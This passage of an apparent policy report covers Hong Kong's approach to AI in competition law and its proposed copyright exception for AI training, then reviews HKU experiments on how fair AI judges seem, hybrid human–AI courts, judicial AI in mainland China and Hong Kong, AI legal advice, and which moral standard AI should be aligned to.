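How specific rules should be is also a question in competition law. Adrian Kuenzler, a deputy director of the Centre, argues for tailoring competition rules to the sector, the firm and the algorithm. Hong Kong's Competition Ordinance relies mainly on general prohibitions, such as the ban on abusing substantial market power. Digital markets are one of the Competition Commission's three enforcement priorities, but HSF Kramer, whose summary runs to March 2026, found no guidance or cases specific to AI.

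A general prohibition leaves much to be decided in each case. An algorithm that ranks restaurants can favour the platform's own partners, while a pricing algorithm may keep prices high because it learns to follow competitors' prices. The two cases require different evidence and remedies, and a duty that suits a dominant platform could drive a new competitor out of business. Tailored rules could take account of these differences.

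The objection is that firms need to know the law before they act. If the rules depend on the details of an algorithm, a company that updates its software weekly may not know which rules apply, and a rival may face different duties for similar conduct. Large firms could also lobby for rules that suit them. This objection is strongest against rules for particular algorithms. Rules for a sector or a named dominant firm can be published in advance and stay in place for years. A regulator could then examine the algorithm as evidence of what the firm did, without writing a separate rule for it.

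### The proposed copyright exception

The most detailed proposal for new AI law concerns copyright. Developers usually copy works to train AI models. Under the present Copyright Ordinance, copying all or a substantial part of a protected work for this purpose infringes copyright unless the developer has a licence or an exception applies. The government wants to add a text and data mining exception, which would allow copying for computer analysis, including AI training, for commercial and non-commercial purposes.

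The exception would have five conditions. The developer must have lawful access to the work, must not use infringing copies, and must keep and disclose records of its sources. The exception would not apply if a relevant licensing scheme is available, or if the owner has opted out. For works publicly available online, an owner would opt out through a signal that software can read.

The government received 62 written submissions in its consultation from July to September 2024:

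| Group | Submissions | View of the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright owners and their organisations | 24 | Nearly all opposed |
| Technology industry | 11 | Almost all in favour |
| Intellectual property and legal groups | 7 | All in favour except one, which took no position |
| Others, including chambers of commerce and individuals | 20 | Majority in favour |

The government cited this general support when it decided to go ahead. But a count of submissions mostly reflects who chose to respond, and the largest identified group was firmly opposed. The published summary doesn't name most respondents, so it doesn't show whether the Law and Technology Centre made a submission.

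Haochen Sun, the HKU law professor who co-edited *Data Sovereignty*, sides with creators. In their submissions, copyright owners said that AI companies already pay publishers and music companies for training data, and that a copyright exception would undermine this market. They also argued that a model's output can compete with the works used to train it, and that creators who earn less may produce less, which would eventually leave developers with less new material. Some owners thought the exception would break the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties, which limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner.

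Several copyright owners objected that the opt-out makes them act to keep a right they already have, which is hardest for small businesses. They wanted an opt-in, under which developers must get permission first. The Standard reported that Kenneth Fok, the legislator for the publishing sector, also asked for an opt-in. The government replied that an opt-in would defeat the purpose of an exception, which is to allow some uses without permission.

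Technology companies were divided over the opt-out. Those against it argued it would remove valuable data and leave models less accurate and more biased. They also said a start-up can't easily check the status of every work. Ng feared that many opt-outs would hold back AI development in the region. Developers can also point to Singapore and Japan, which have broad exceptions for commercial use. If Hong Kong's rules are much stricter, a company may train its model elsewhere.

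In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief on Europe, Biga (2026) accepts that an opt-out is a workable compromise but argues that it gives up some of the economic gains of an unrestricted exception. He adds that copyright would still protect creators against infringing output. This addresses only part of the creators' complaint, because a newspaper can lose readers to a model that copies none of its sentences.

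The government planned to introduce a bill in the first half of 2025. It had announced no update after the legislature's last regular meeting of that year, according to *Text and Data Mining (TDM) Exception*, an HKU blog post for researchers that is separate from the Centre. HSF Kramer's 2026 summary also reported no progress. The current law therefore still applies, and developers lack the certainty the government promised them.

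### A firm that trains on news articles

Suppose a Hong Kong company wants to train a chatbot on 100,000 articles from a local newspaper's website. Under current law, it needs the newspaper's permission to copy them unless an exception applies. Copyright doesn't protect the facts in the articles, so the company could have staff read them and write their own summaries. But training a chatbot on the articles normally requires copying them.

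Under the proposed exception, the company would first check that it had lawful access, so it could not get round a paywall or use a pirated archive. It would then look for a licensing scheme that covers the newspaper and for a machine-readable opt-out on the website. If it found either, it would need permission, as it does now. Otherwise, it could copy the articles without paying, as long as it kept and disclosed records of its sources. The main change is that a newspaper that does nothing would lose control over the use of its articles for training, whereas it now keeps that control.

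Taorui Guan, another deputy director of the Centre, and a co-author, Lin, have proposed an "AI harbour", adapted from the safe harbour that protects online services from copyright liability. Unlike an exception, which makes copying lawful, a safe harbour protects a company from liability only while it meets set conditions.

In the 2024 consultation, one group of intellectual property practitioners suggested a safe harbour for AI developers. Under the proposal, a developer would not be liable if its chatbot reproduced a newspaper article in response to a user's prompt, provided the developer took reasonable steps to stop this after a complaint. This safe harbour would cover only output, so the developer would still need a licence or an exception to copy the articles for training. If a safe harbour also covered training, the developer could use the articles without a licence while it met the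 conditions, and the newspaper's protection would depend on how strict those conditions were.

The government rejected a safe harbour for developers, arguing that they have at least partial control over what their systems produce, unlike services that merely carry other people's material. That control is a better reason to attach strict conditions to a safe harbour, such as requiring filters against copied articles, than to refuse one altogether, because even a careful developer can't predict every prompt.

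The opt-out may matter less for news than the dispute suggests, because publishers could set up a joint licensing scheme. The exception would not apply to articles in the scheme, even if no newspaper had opted out. It would then apply mainly to works that nobody licenses and whose owners have not objected. The duty to disclose sources would matter more to newspapers. David Wong, the director of intellectual property, told legislators that owners can sue when they discover an infringement, but a newspaper can rarely tell from a chatbot's answers which articles its developer copied.

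## Experiments on AI judges, AI legal advice and moral standards for machines

The debate over AI judges is about what courts owe people. One side focuses on results and argues that people are better off with software if it decides cases more accurately, cheaply and consistently than judges do. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato argued in 1977 that a computer would treat rich and poor litigants alike unless someone programmed it to be biased. The other side holds that a court owes people a hearing, and reasons given by someone accountable for them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by the affected person's participation in the decision through evidence and argument. The Nation (2026) gave a popular version of this view, arguing that robot judges only compute and so cannot make people feel heard.

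Part of this dispute is about facts. An experiment can measure whether people find a machine's decision less fair, and whether a hearing changes their minds. It can't show that people have no right to a human judge, even if they would be content without one. Benjamin Chen, the Centre's director, has worked on the factual part with colleagues at several universities. (He is not the Yongxi Chen who wrote about social credit.)

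### The human–AI fairness gap

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to read about a man named John Smith. In one version, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail because his family depends on his income. In the others, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He loses in every version.

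The team randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was a flowchart that anyone could follow or too complex to explain simply. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In hearings before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

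In the first experiment, with 1,710 people in September 2020, participants rated the algorithm's decisions 0.47 points less fair on average than the same decisions by a human, a difference called the human–AI fairness gap. The team found no clear sign that the gap was larger for sentencing than for the refund, although sentencing calls for moral judgment. A second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story and found a gap of 0.58 points. The gap is real but moderate. The reported standard error implies that it is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual ratings spread.

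The second experiment's estimates show what a hearing did:

| Who decided on bail | Average fairness without a hearing | Average fairness with a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A machine's procedure scored higher when it included a hearing, which is evidence against The Nation's claim, at least among people reading about someone else's case. Understandable reasoning raised the score about as much. An algorithm with both scored roughly the same as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues therefore propose "algorithmic offsetting", or giving the machine's procedure features that the human one lacks.

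That comparison favors the machine, because the human judge scored about 0.65 points higher when both held a hearing. Offsetting is most persuasive where the litigant would realistically otherwise get a hurried human decision without a hearing.

The team also asked why people preferred the human. Its statistical analysis attributed 29% of the gap to beliefs about accuracy, 27% to beliefs about thoroughness, 12% to whether the decision-maker seemed to understand John, and only 2% to whether John seemed to have had his say. The team infers that the gap could shrink if algorithms prove more accurate. However, the analysis assumes that no unmeasured attitude, such as a general dislike of machines, affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, and the team acknowledges that it can't verify this. Participants had also read that the algorithm was very accurate and evidently doubted it, so publishing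 accuracy figures may not be enough.

A more basic objection is that a procedure can seem fair without being fair. A biased court could score well if it were polite. The paper accepts this distinction but replies that perceptions still matter, because people obey the law partly because they think it fair. That is a good reason to study perceptions, but it does not justify choosing a procedure on ratings alone. The ratings also come from observers who spent a few minutes on an invented case. A defendant in custody would remember whether he had had a hearing, but about a fifth of these observers could not correctly recall whether John had had one.

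### What a human reviewer changes

Courts are more likely to give judges software than to replace them with it. In a hybrid procedure, a human sees the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested hybrid procedures in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration.

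Pascal Langenbach, one of the authors, set out the design when he presented an earlier version with more than 4,800 observations, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025). The team randomly assigned each participant to read about one of three courts:

1. In the robot court, an algorithm decided and no human checked it.
2. In the human court, a judge decided without any algorithm.
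3. In the hybrid court, a judge decided with an algorithm's help.

In the human and hybrid courts, the judge's review was either thorough or brief. Comparing the robot court with the human court measures the fairness gap. Comparing the hybrid court with the human court shows how much of that gap remains when a judge makes the final decision, and comparing thorough and brief reviews shows whether the judge's effort matters.

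The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap between robot and human courts, even when the judge did very little. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but partial among Black liberals. In the earlier version, the gap was also significantly smaller among Black participants than among White participants. This may be because people who trust human judges less see less to lose when a machine takes over, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

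The paper warns of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check can make a bad algorithm look legitimate, although the result seems encouraging for a court that wants to use AI without losing public confidence. A judge who approves sixty bail recommendations in a morning might seem as fair as one who reads every file. Public approval is therefore a poor test of whether oversight works, and the same caution applies to the Privacy Commissioner's advice to keep a person in control of high-risk decisions.

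Much of the evidence suggests that judges do not defer to software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed research on the risk scores that some criminal courts use, and found that these scores change bail and sentencing decisions little or not at all. This weakens the fear of automatic approval, but it also weakens the case for the hybrid procedure, since software that judges ignore can't make their decisions more accurate. A fluent draft judgment is probably harder to set aside than a risk score, because a judge who rejects the draft has to write another.

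Giving reasons may be a better remedy than adding a token reviewer. Arian Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, which Erasmus University Rotterdam lists as a 2026 publication, reports that reasons make public decisions seem fairer. Reasons also give the losing party something to challenge on appeal, which a reviewer's signature does not.

### AI in mainland and Hong Kong courts

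Mainland courts adopted technology early, partly to deal with backlogs. In 2020 Zhiyu Li of Durham University and Benjamin Chen published a survey of about 1,000 internet users and interviews with more than 100 people seeking legal aid. They found that the technology was making courts more efficient and giving litigants cheaper ways to settle, according to Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the Supreme People's Court launched its own legal language model, Faxin, in late 2024.

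*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025), an article the Centre lists among its research, describes how judges at a court in Shenzhen work with such a model. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last no matter how good the technology becomes, because judges remain responsible for the outcome.

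The Shenzhen procedure is almost the reverse of the one in Chen's experiments, where the algorithm recommends first. It protects the judge's independence better because the model doesn't suggest who should win. But writing reasons is also a check on judges, who may change their minds when they find that their argument doesn't work. A model that can argue for either side weakens this check. The litigant would receive full reasons, which people in the experiments valued, without knowing whether they were the judge's actual reasons.

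In an opinion issued in December 2022, the Supreme People's Court said that AI must never replace a judge's decision, however advanced the technology. The opinion lets users decline AI assistance and calls for building "core socialist values" into judicial AI, a subject that Chen's fairness ratings do not cover. The Centre scheduled a seminar on this subject for 23 September 2026 by Daniel Sprick of the University of Cologne, titled *Judging by Algorithm: Socialist Core Values and China's "Trustworthy" Judicial AI*. Litigants and the state may want different things from a trustworthy system. For example, a tenant wants the software to weigh the evidence against the landlord properly, while a court president may care more that judgments across the province agree with official policy.

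Hong Kong's Judiciary is more cautious. Its July 2024 guidelines let judges and staff use generative AI for tasks such as summarising, translation and administrative writing if they check the results and protect confidential information. Judges may not delegate judicial decisions to AI, and the guidelines advise against using it for legal analysis, so they seem to rule out the Shenzhen method. These limits sacrifice some speed but leave the reasoning to the judge, who is accountable for the decision.

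At an HKU law lecture in October 2026, the barrister 許文恩, who chairs the Bar Association's committee on AI and conduct, said that lawyers and litigants have a duty of accuracy that nobody can pass to a machine. Hong Kong courts had not yet issued a judgment on the misuse of AI in litigation, but English courts had found errors in documents that lawyers prepared with AI, according to Sing Tao Daily's *港大法律講座探討AI訴訟應用 許文恩強調各方有責任確保準確不誤導法庭* (2026).

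### Legal advice from an AI or a lawyer

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and Li (2026) tested reactions to advice that is legally correct but socially controversial, where a client might think the law itself is wrong. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data, and recruited 3,348 adults in mainland China. All participants judged the same legal advice, but some read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human lawyer. The advice came either with or without reasoning.

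The label made no overall difference to how reasonable people found the advice. Since the content was identical, this is fairly good evidence against a general aversion to AI advice. Opposite reactions could still have cancelled out, for instance if some people trusted a machine's knowledge of the law while others doubted its understanding of their situation.

A separate study by Joshua Krook of the University of Southampton and colleagues had broadly similar results. Lawyers Weekly reported that participants who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's, while those who knew it were about equally willing to follow either. When asked to tell the two apart, participants scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Krook suggested that people may like the model's concise and more sophisticated language.

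The difference in results between Chen's experiments on judges and *Beyond Accuracy* may mean that people accept machines as advisers but not as judges, because a defendant is bound by a ruling, while a client can ignore advice. It could also come from the country or the question, since Chen's experiments asked American participants about fairness and *Beyond Accuracy* asked mainland participants about reasonableness.

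The main risk with AI legal advice is probably that people will trust it too much. All the advice in *Beyond Accuracy* was correct, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a mistake. If they judge an AI's advice much as they judge a lawyer's, and prefer its style, a confidently worded error could do real damage. This strengthens the case for tools like CLIC's recommender, which only point to existing text.

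### One runaway train, three moral standards

When moral views conflict, the makers of an AI system must decide whose expectations it should meet. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) distinguishes three possible standards: how a human should act in a situation, how a machine should act in the same situation, and how a human should program the machine to act.

They tested these with a dilemma about a mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering and will hit a wall, killing them all. Someone at the switch can send it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. In August 2025, 1,002 US adults each read one of four versions. The decision-maker was a repairman, an advanced repair robot, the same robot with a note that the company's engineers had programmed it, or the engineers themselves. In the last version, the robot still stood at the switch, but the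 questions were about what the engineers should program it to do.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should go to the side rail |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Out of 100 people, about 79 would want the robot to divert the train, but only 65 would want engineers to program it to do so, even though one miner dies and four live in both cases. The difference of 13.4 points is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). If opinions were the same, a difference this large would appear in about one in a thousand such experiments. Answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question.

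Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a single desperate choice at the switch but object to programming because it makes sacrificing miners a standing policy. Alternatively, they suggest, people may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. In written comments, 12.4% of participants who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without the note. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the comments and treat these results as exploratory.

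The experiment shows fairly clearly that mentioning the programmers matters, but it is weaker evidence for three separate standards. People judged the programmed robot and its engineers almost alike, so the reminder that someone had designed the machine seems to account for most of the effect. The 7.8-point difference between the engineers and the repairman on the second question also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). A majority favoured diverting the train in every version, so a company that followed majority opinion would write the same program under any of the three standards.

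The choice of standard matters more where opinion is evenly divided, or where a company wants to respect a large minority. It would also matter in court. A judge who refuses John bail decides one case, while an official who sets the risk level at which software recommends refusing bail decides thousands in advance. If the standing-rule explanation is right, people would hold the official to a stricter standard than the judge. They might also view the software more harshly if they learned who had set that level, even though a visible human reviewer made algorithms seem fairer in the hybrid experiments.

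Chen and Xie acknowledge that a stylised dilemma with yes-or-no answers can't capture how strongly people feel, and that Americans may not be typical. Their story also leaves open what "programmed" means. Engineers who write an explicit rule to sacrifice one miner have chosen that outcome, but today's AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data, and people may blame the engineers less for a choice they didn't explicitly program.
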